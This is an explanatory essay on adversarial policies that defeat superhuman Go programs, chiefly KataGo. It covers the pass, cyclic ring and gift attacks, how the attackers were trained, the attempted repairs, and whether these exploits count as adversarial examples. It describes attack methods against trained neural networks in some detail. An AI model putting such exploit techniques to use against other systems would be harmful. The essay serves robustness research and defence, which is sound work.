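KataGo learns by playing against itself, training its policy to match the results of its search and its value to predict who wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human. At 512 visits they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human player at the time. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead wins about 98% of games. The estimate links several programs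 through their results against one another, so it assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

### Adversarial policies and exploitability

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail, using only legal moves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a finish line. The runner had learned by practising against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The group then trained a new blocker for 20 million steps against this runner, which was no longer learning. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%.

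The group hid the blocker's position from the runner to test whether seeing the blocker caused the falls. The "blinded" runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker but did worse than before against the normal one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the falls. Training the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that tripped the retrained runner.

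Such attacks give a lower bound on a player's exploitability, which measures how badly the player does against its worst possible opponent. If v* is the average result that optimal play guarantees and v(π, b) is the average result of player π against opponent b, the exploitability of π is

v* − min over b of v(π, b)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each does worst against an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

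Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that this measure is too coarse for games like chess and Go. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the worst-case opponent for each wins every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy. Their method keeps the victim fixed, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary learning problem for the opponent.

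In Leduc poker, a simplified game small enough to calculate the best possible result exactly, the learned opponent achieved 93% of that result against a weak program. It won about 2.2 points per game, compared with 0.72 for a nearly optimal player. The nearly optimal player is hard to beat but is not designed to exploit weak opponents, so ordinary matches can greatly understate how exploitable a program is.

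The group also beat a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, at Go. Their program kept playing until the board was almost full, and AlphaZero then passed, ending the game in a position it wrongly evaluated as a win. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded AlphaZero the game, but the computer rules counted those stones. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the paper, in which the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that this copy's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

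### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker grey-box access to a fixed version of KataGo, which meant it could not see the network's weights. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attack adapts KataGo's own training procedure. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself. It learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. The adversary's network is much smaller than the victim's and needs about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position.

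The adversary's search has to predict KataGo's moves, and ordinary search would assume that KataGo chooses them the way the adversary does. The modified search instead runs KataGo's own network at KataGo's turns and samples a move from its policy. This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search would then need about 4,096 times as much compute, so the group used this version only in limited tests.

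An untrained network would lose every game against KataGo and learn little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which its developers had published, and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. After reaching the strongest version, they kept increasing how much it searched. The adversary could also learn something from lost games, because it was trained with KataGo's procedure, which includes additional tasks such as predicting which player will own each point.

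### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo had a huge lead. KataGo then passed and the adversary did too, which ended the game. The rules removed dead stones only from completely secure areas, so the adversary scored its corner while its scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the area around them.

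KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's smaller network predicted the results of these games accurately, so the positions were not too difficult for a neural network to evaluate.

KataGo's pass was a mistake under the rules in force, although a human player might call the adversary's win a technicality. Wang and colleagues say that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style scoring, and that KataGo had trained on these rules and was set to use them. A small amount of search was enough to prevent the mistake. At 8 visits, the attack's win rate fell to 15%, though it was 88% when the adversary modelled the victim's search accurately. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked.

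The group then changed KataGo's code so that the program could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass attack lost every test game against this version.

### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, the new adversary learned to capture a large ring of stones. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

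1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. From move 74, it uses the apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones there loop around the small group and join up to form a ring.
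4. The adversary gradually closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo could still save it with simple moves that a person who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere.
5. At move 189, the adversary makes the capture unavoidable. Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo is too far behind to recover.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The network seems to greatly overestimate the safety of these ring-shaped groups.

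These are the adversary's results with 600 visits of its own:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original version show that the attack did not depend on the patch. The last two rates are less certain, because with 50 games a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in reasonable time, the group also split KataGo's search into many parallel threads, which tends to weaken it slightly at a given number of visits.

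The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

Training the adversary took 14.0% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

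All these figures are for KataGo in 2022. Its developers have since trained it on cyclic positions, but *Adversarial policies in Go* describes newer attacks that defeat retrained versions.

### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

Beating KataGo by playing better Go would not be an attack, so Wang and colleagues also tested their adversaries against people. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, and beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. The group also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

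The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversaries did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single rating per player cannot represent this loop, because rating KataGo above amateurs and amateurs above the adversary implies that KataGo will beat the adversary nearly every time. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among highly skilled Go players. Self-play does not reliably remove them, because a program that practises against itself may never meet an opponent that plays badly for 180 moves to capture one group.

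### What more search can fix

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, but a realistic amount of search removes only part of the weakness. The Go expert chose ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game that it had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

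Further training made the adversary's traps deeper. In 25 games that KataGo lost at the lower search level, its last chance to avoid capture came an average of 6.4 moves before the earliest possible capture. In 25 losses to the final adversary at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Two extra moves make a large difference because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each move. With five plausible moves per turn, there would be 15,625 sequences of six moves and 390,625 of eight.

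Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and had it search each one for 1 billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so adding search is not a practical way to remove the weakness.

An attacker might be able to win more than 82% of games at 1 million visits. The adversary lost nine of those 50 games, but in five of the nine it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Its search had modelled KataGo as playing without search. When the group gave the simulated KataGo 100 visits per move, the adversary found the right move in three of the five positions, and when they gave it 100,000, the adversary found the right move in all five. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own, however, did not improve its results.

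### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary also beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Both programs searched enough to play at a level Wang and colleagues consider superhuman, and an earlier ELF OpenGo network had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The adversary's win rates were low compared with those against KataGo, but it was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

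The final cyclic adversary beat a version of KataGo from partway through training but did poorly against a much earlier, weaker one. According to the team's expert, the early version was probably no better at recognising the danger, but it made more defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

People can use the attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without help from a computer. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits.

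His success rate against Leela Zero was far higher than the adversary's, even allowing for the program's lower search setting in those nine games, probably because he could respond to Leela Zero's moves and play the rest of the board well. In one game he gave JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start and still won. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine.

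Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs are still superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the word "superhuman" because strong players can beat the best programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until their adversary found it.

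## Causes of the Go weakness and attempts to repair it

KataGo misjudges large rings of stones so regularly that its network probably has a specific fault in how it evaluates groups. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network counts a group's liberties by a shortcut that works on almost every shape but counts some liberties more than once on a ring. He has since trained KataGo on ring positions, and other researchers have tried two other repairs. Newly trained attackers have defeated all three.

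### How a ring could upset the count

Wang and colleagues attacked convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines the information at each point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to travel one point at a time over many layers. Wu suggests that the network has learned to relay running totals. For example, if the total arriving at a stone from the east is three liberties and the stone has one of its own, the network would pass a total of four to the west. Adding the totals from every direction to the stone's own liberties would give the count for the whole group.

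In a line of 12 stones with three liberties in all, a stone near the middle with no liberty of its own receives a total of 1 from the left and 2 from the right. This gives the correct sum of 3. The sum is also correct for a group that branches, because each direction leads to different stones.

If the line is bent until its ends touch, keeping the same three liberties, a stone's left and right sides lead to the same stones. After 11 steps, the total from each side includes all three liberties, so the stone's count is 6. After another 12 steps, each total has counted every liberty again, and the count is 12. The ring has only three liberties, so it will normally lose the race to capture if the enemy stones around it have five, but a count of 6 or 12 makes it look safe.

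A correct method has to track which stones it has already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity. Training puts little pressure on the network to learn this. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, estimated that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games (*Ars Technica article about go*). Even when the method miscounts, the ring often survives, because some points that would be false eyes in an ordinary group are real eyes in a ring. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually reported in Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, appear in every game, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

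Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he cut the surrounding group at one point, so that it no longer linked back to itself, but kept the inner enemy stones surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the group or between it and the stones inside. He also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions, and all three badly misjudged them.

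These tests show that the closed ring causes the error, but not that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Wu's stated confidence of more than 70% applies to the general idea that convolutions and a shortage of examples explain the weakness, even if he has the details wrong. In the forum thread, he also allows that the network may be counting eyes instead of liberties. Researchers could test the repeated-counting explanation by adding liberties one at a time to a doomed ring and to the same group with a gap in it. If the explanation is right, each added liberty should raise the network's confidence more for the ring.

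### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completes or breaks a ring but leaves the best moves and the likely winner the same. In a pair taken from a real game, changing the colour of one stone alters the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

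Each main layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number per point of the board. In layer 26, two channels stood out because their values changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same two stood out in all three pairs of this kind, though less strongly in the pair where the ring was safe from capture. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the moved stone made no difference, the two channels did not stand out. They did stand out when the group compared the original network with a later version trained on ring positions.

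The network therefore contains a signal that depends on whether the ring is closed. Wang and colleagues caution that the error may begin before layer 26, because the retrained network already differed clearly from the original at around layer 21. The late difference is weak support for Wu's relay. A total needs many layers to travel round a large ring, but any judgement involving a large part of the board would probably form late. The group suggests intervening on the two channels. Altering them and checking whether KataGo then evaluates rings correctly would be a stronger test than comparing their values.

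### Three repairs and the attacks on them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs by training new attackers against the repaired networks. They used the same method and grey-box access as the original attack, and their attackers searched 600 visits per move. In the table, an attacker's compute includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

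| Repaired network | Attacker | Network's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New attacker that builds a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
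| KataGo, May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

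The 47% in the first row comes from Wang and colleagues. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024 need only 64 visits to play better than any human.

### Training from hand-made positions

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions in which the ring attack is already under way. Wu picked these positions from the attacker's games and spent hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other kinds of ring.

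This worked well against the original attacker, which won 118 of 2,000 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo did not search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, which took the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. The attacker learned to build the ring at the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000.

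In February 2024, Wu added positions from two newer attacks to the training games. By May, the ring attacker that had won 65% of games against the December network won only 3% at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues then produced the attacker with the larger ring, using 293 GPU-days of further training. Its 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is lower than the original attacker's results against the unrepaired KataGo, so the repair has probably blocked some versions of the attack. The attacker trained against the December network also formed almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that few other shapes still worked.

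The repair used very little computation. KataGo's training used roughly 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If about 0.3% of that went to games beginning with rings, the repair used around 55 GPU-days, less than a fifth of the computation needed to retrain the last attacker. These results therefore show that a few hand-made examples are not enough, but the effect of a much larger number remains unknown.

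### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues' second repair gave the attacks a much larger part in training. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stop improving.
2. Train the attacker further against the improved KataGo.

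Learning to beat a known attack takes much less compute than finding attacks to learn from. The defensive steps took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacking steps took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%.

The final network beat all the attackers it had trained against. It was slightly weaker at ordinary play than the 2022 version, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. But the attacker trained in the ninth round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

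That attacker had trained against every intermediate version of its opponent, an advantage an outsider would lack. To imitate an outsider, the group trained a fresh attacker from an early copy of the original one, saved before it had learned to build rings. The fresh attacker still discovered a ring attack. In its games, KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of several exposed stones, but it connected two parts of the ring instead and lost all of it on the next move.

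The fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A second attacker, which started from the fully trained original attacker, won 91% and 5%. When the group cut the attackers' search to 64 visits, both still won at least 55% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, so their success at that setting did not depend on searching more than KataGo.

Nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against an outsider with a limited budget, provided it searches a lot. Tseng and colleagues do not call the network safe at high visits. The original attacker had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against heavy search, so a stalled attacker may still improve. The ninth-round attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never trained against, so an attack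 that one developer finds in private could work on another developer's program.

Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, but the rings varied in size, position on the board and the stones inside them. A person can defend against nearly all of these versions in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this practically every time. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had met, but what it learned did not transfer to the next one.

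### A network without convolutions

Several programs lose to ring attacks, and *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that they all appear to use convolutional networks. To test whether convolutions cause the weakness, the third repair replaces them with a vision transformer. It divides the board into small patches, here 2 × 2 points. In each layer, every patch can use information directly from every other patch, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

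Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. They estimate that training took 563 GPU-days, after correcting for settings that had slowed it down. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed far more search to play well, but they estimate that it reaches about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other game in an opening that KataGo's developers had fixed in their own program by adding training positions, which the transformer was not trained on.

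The retrained attacker beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the retraining took only 409 GPU-days. Even the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so the transformer shared a weakness with networks of a very different design. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten other programs with the ring attack, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it easier to attack than the repaired KataGo networks.

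The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13 × 13 board, although a smaller board should have helped if the problem were that its 16 layers were too few to process the whole board. The group also constructed an 11 × 11 position with a ring in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly, so more search could fix the error on this small board.

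Network design may still matter a little. A convolutional network the group trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as still vulnerable, but more robust on ring positions than a similar convolutional network.

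### The gift attack

One of the new attacks exploits superko instead of rings. Superko is a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko makes that move illegal. A dead group of the attacker's stones therefore comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

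This attacker was trained with 6% as much compute as the December 2023 network and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits. Its win rate fell sharply when the network used more than 1,024 visits. It won no games against the 2022 version of KataGo or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits. After Wu added examples to the training games, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

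The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and because the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the rule did not exist. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko setting. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

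In this explanation, as in his account of the ring, the network has learned a rule of thumb that self-play almost never contradicts. The main difference is how far ahead KataGo must search. In a gift attack, KataGo loses the group within two or three moves, so a moderate search finds the danger, but in a ring attack the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. Pelrine's gift attack worked when KataGo did not search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

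### Convolutions, self-play or too few examples

Wu hypothesizes that convolutional networks tend to learn a relay that goes wrong on rings, and that ordinary games contain too few rings to correct it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, and their transformer does show that a network can have the weakness without convolutions.

The result is weaker evidence against the idea of a faulty count. A transformer also works in layers and could learn to add up totals without recording which stones it has counted. Wu notes that programmers often make the same mistake, writing code that works on branching structures but fails on loops, because the faulty version is shorter. Before the experiment, he said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The experiment measured only evaluations and results, so it does not show how the transformer judges a ring.

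With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that practises against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots. If it misjudges a threatened ring as safe, neither side tries to capture the ring, and the network rarely gets a result that would correct its estimate. This explains well why the error survives so much training, but the group reached the explanation by elimination. The affected programs share more than self-play, and the group allows that deep learning in general could be responsible.

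Training on human games would also leave this gap, because large rings are rare in professional games. The self-play explanation is therefore compatible with Wu's and offers a reason for the shortage of examples he describes. Researchers could test the self-play explanation by training a program against a varied population of opponents, an approach Tseng and colleagues suggest, and seeing whether it learns to defend rings without being shown the attack.

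A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the weakness either, unless the network needs a great many. In the nine-round experiment, almost a fifth of the games were against a ring attacker, and the next version of the attack still worked. Wu argues that ring fights vary enormously, depending on the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, the state of the stones inside and the liberties of every group involved. He thinks KataGo applies too little of what it knows about ordinary fights to these positions. But a network that could count correctly around any ring should not need to learn so many variations separately. More likely, the extra training taught KataGo to recognise certain kinds of ring as dangerous without correcting its faulty way of counting.

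### Networks since May 2024

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed since. That month, its developers began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software could not run it. KataGo's notes for a May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers, which the playing program could not yet use. By August, KataGo had released transformer networks, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* by AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that has switched to them. AI Sensei reports stronger analysis at the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

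That claim comes from a company promoting its own service, and it concerns ordinary games, where large rings rarely appear. Better play in such games is poor evidence of resistance to the attack. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer and a convolutional network for comparison, both played better but lost more often to the original attacker.

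## Is the Go exploit an adversarial example?

The ring attack on KataGo fits the broad definition of an adversarial example but not the narrow one. Neither definition covers whether the attack works for the same reason that a perturbed photograph fools an image classifier.

### How the exploit fits each definition

The input is the position KataGo faces when it makes its decisive mistake, together with the recent moves. An attacker trained for this purpose reaches that position using only legal moves. The rules of Go determine whether the ring can survive, and KataGo gets this wrong, though someone with a few months' experience might get it right. The exploit therefore satisfies the first five questions of the checklist, which are all the broad definition requires.

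The narrow definition also requires an ordinary input that the system handled correctly and a small change to that input. The ring attack has neither, because each game starts from an empty board and the attacker builds its trap over a long series of moves. Without an original position to measure distance from, it isn't possible to set a budget for the size of the change.

Someone who perturbs an image file controls every pixel, but an attacker playing KataGo can only influence the position, because KataGo places about half the stones. The position still counts as designed, because the attacker learned which moves lead KataGo into it.

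Wang and colleagues also found pairs of positions that differ by one stone, which closes or breaks the ring. The change barely alters the score, but KataGo judges the two positions very differently. If the perturbation budget is one stone, such a pair looks like an adversarial example in the narrow sense. However, the position being changed is already unusual, because it contains a huge, almost closed ring.

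### Two stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked Go programs in a way that fits the narrow definition much better. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference.

1. Choose a position that the program under attack judges correctly.
2. List the "meaningless" stones, which lie inside one player's secure territory and change the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The judge is a strong version of KataGo, called the examiner, which searches 800 positions.
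3. Add one of these stones, or one of each colour, and leave the same player to move.
4. Check that the examiner's estimate has barely changed. The attack succeeds if the program's own estimate is now wrong by at least 50 points, or if its chosen move costs at least 50 points.

The examiner might make the same mistake as the program on the altered board. To reduce this risk, the group also made it examine the position that follows the best move from the original board.

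In one example, KataGo is playing Black and can capture a large group of white stones. After researchers added two stones in distant parts of the board, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing the group, a mistake that amateurs can see.

The group used 99 games, which were between programs, between professionals, or between a program and a professional. A game counted as a success if any position in it led to an error. With up to two added stones and no search, the attack produced a badly wrong estimate in 98% to 100% of games and a losing move in 92% to 97%, depending on which of four programs it targeted.

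Search made the attack harder. The group tested this only on KataGo and only on 19 games. With 25 positions searched per move, the attack produced a wrong estimate in 89% of games and a losing move in all of them. With 50, it produced a wrong estimate in 58% of games and a losing move in 68%. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but the detailed results give it as the rate for wrong estimates. These tests may not have reached a superhuman level, which Wang and colleagues put at about 128 visits.

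Three amateurs checked 100 sampled examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer discussion. They could always see that the program's new move was losing when it had not searched, but could confirm this for only 70% of the moves when it had, because the mistakes were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection also applies to the version with one added stone, because one of the players then has to pass so that the same player is next to move.

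Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They found that the programs rely too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the same history, the rate of losing moves without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The strange history therefore explains some of the errors, but most of them remained after averaging.

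Whether the inputs are realistic affects the threat model but not whether KataGo's answer is wrong. These positions meet the narrow definition, with a budget of two stones, if the attacker may edit the board but not if the attacker has to play a normal game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not lead a program into such positions. They also dismissed the first attack by Wang's group, the pass attack, because it won only under computer scoring. That criticism does not apply to the ring attack, which captures the stones on the board.

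### The argument for a common cause

The argument that photographs and Go programs fail for the same reason has four premises.

1. Training rewards a network for correct answers on its training data, whatever rule produces them.
2. A wrong rule can do as well on that data as the right one, or better, and may be easier to learn.
3. The wrong rule and the right one disagree on some inputs outside the data.
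4. An attacker's search can find those inputs even if ordinary use almost never produces them.

Training rewards a model for its answers, not for how it reaches them. An image classifier learns to match labels, and KataGo learns to match the results of its own searches and games. Almost by definition, a wrong rule must disagree with the right one on some input.

The premise about a wrong rule that works as well as the right one has less support. For Go, it rests on Wu's hypothesis that the network counts liberties by a shortcut that fails on large rings, and he says he has no explicit evidence that KataGo counts this way.

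The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that networks trained on photographs use fragile patterns that carry real information about what is in the picture, so a network that ignores them loses accuracy. By contrast, a Go program that counted liberties correctly would lose nothing, except perhaps some of the network's capacity. Tseng and colleagues argue more generally that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well and resisting attack.

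The ring error is therefore closer to the four-pixel classifier's lopsided weights than to a non-robust feature. Those weights were no more accurate than even ones. The ring error also resembles the errors that Nakkiran called bugs, since it would not help a program play better. But each of Nakkiran's bugs was specific to one network, while several independently trained programs misjudge rings.

Attackers find inputs that ordinary use misses, but the amount of computing required varies widely. A gradient attack on a photograph usually takes seconds or minutes. Wang and colleagues trained the ring attacker with computing equivalent to 2,223 days on one V100 graphics card.

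The argument succeeds, but its conclusion is very general, because the same premises describe almost any failure of a trained system on unfamiliar inputs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists the attacks on KataGo alongside a failure that needed no attacker, ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders, a common pattern that novices learn. If "common cause" means only that networks learn imperfect rules, then perturbed photographs, rings and ladders all share it, but this doesn't explain why such small changes to a photograph can cause errors.

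### The argument against

The biggest difference is how close the errors are to ordinary inputs. Nearly every photograph has a tiny perturbation that fools an undefended network, but an ordinary Go position is usually many moves away from a dangerous ring. An explanation of image attacks therefore has to account for errors near almost every input, rather than an error on one rare kind of shape, as in the ring attack.

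Lan and colleagues' results weaken this contrast, because adding a few stones to positions from ordinary games could cause errors. But their success rates are measured per game, and a game contains hundreds of positions, so the results do not show that most positions are within a few stones of an error. In the attack on KataGo's choice of move, with no search and up to two added stones, their program had to test an average of about 128,000 altered boards per game.

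The ring attack also gives little support to two of the main explanations of image attacks. One is that tiny changes to thousands of inputs can add up, and the other relies on theorems about small distances between points in high-dimensional spaces. A Go stone is either on the board or not, and the attacker needs dozens of them in a particular arrangement. Wu's hypothesis involves a sum that grows too large, but it would do so because a few liberties are counted repeatedly, not because thousands of faint signals add up.

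People can also understand the ring attack, whereas a perturbation usually looks like noise. Kellin Pelrine learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because whether people can describe an error depends partly on whether they have a word for the pattern, and Go players already talk about groups and liberties. Some image errors are just as easy to describe. For example, some networks applied the label "shovel" whenever a picture contained snow. The ring attack resembles the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A more than it resembles a perturbed image, since both are valid but unusual inputs that several networks get wrong in the same way.

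The argument against a common cause is more convincing when applied to specific mechanisms. Researchers have no evidence that fragile features, accumulated small changes or high-dimensional geometry produce the ring error. They have not ruled out superposition, the overlapping storage of features, because nobody appears to have measured it in a Go network.

### Transfer, confidence and failed repairs

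Image attacks and the ring attack share three well-known features. Both work on systems they were not made for, both cause high-confidence mistakes, and training on known attacks does not stop new ones.

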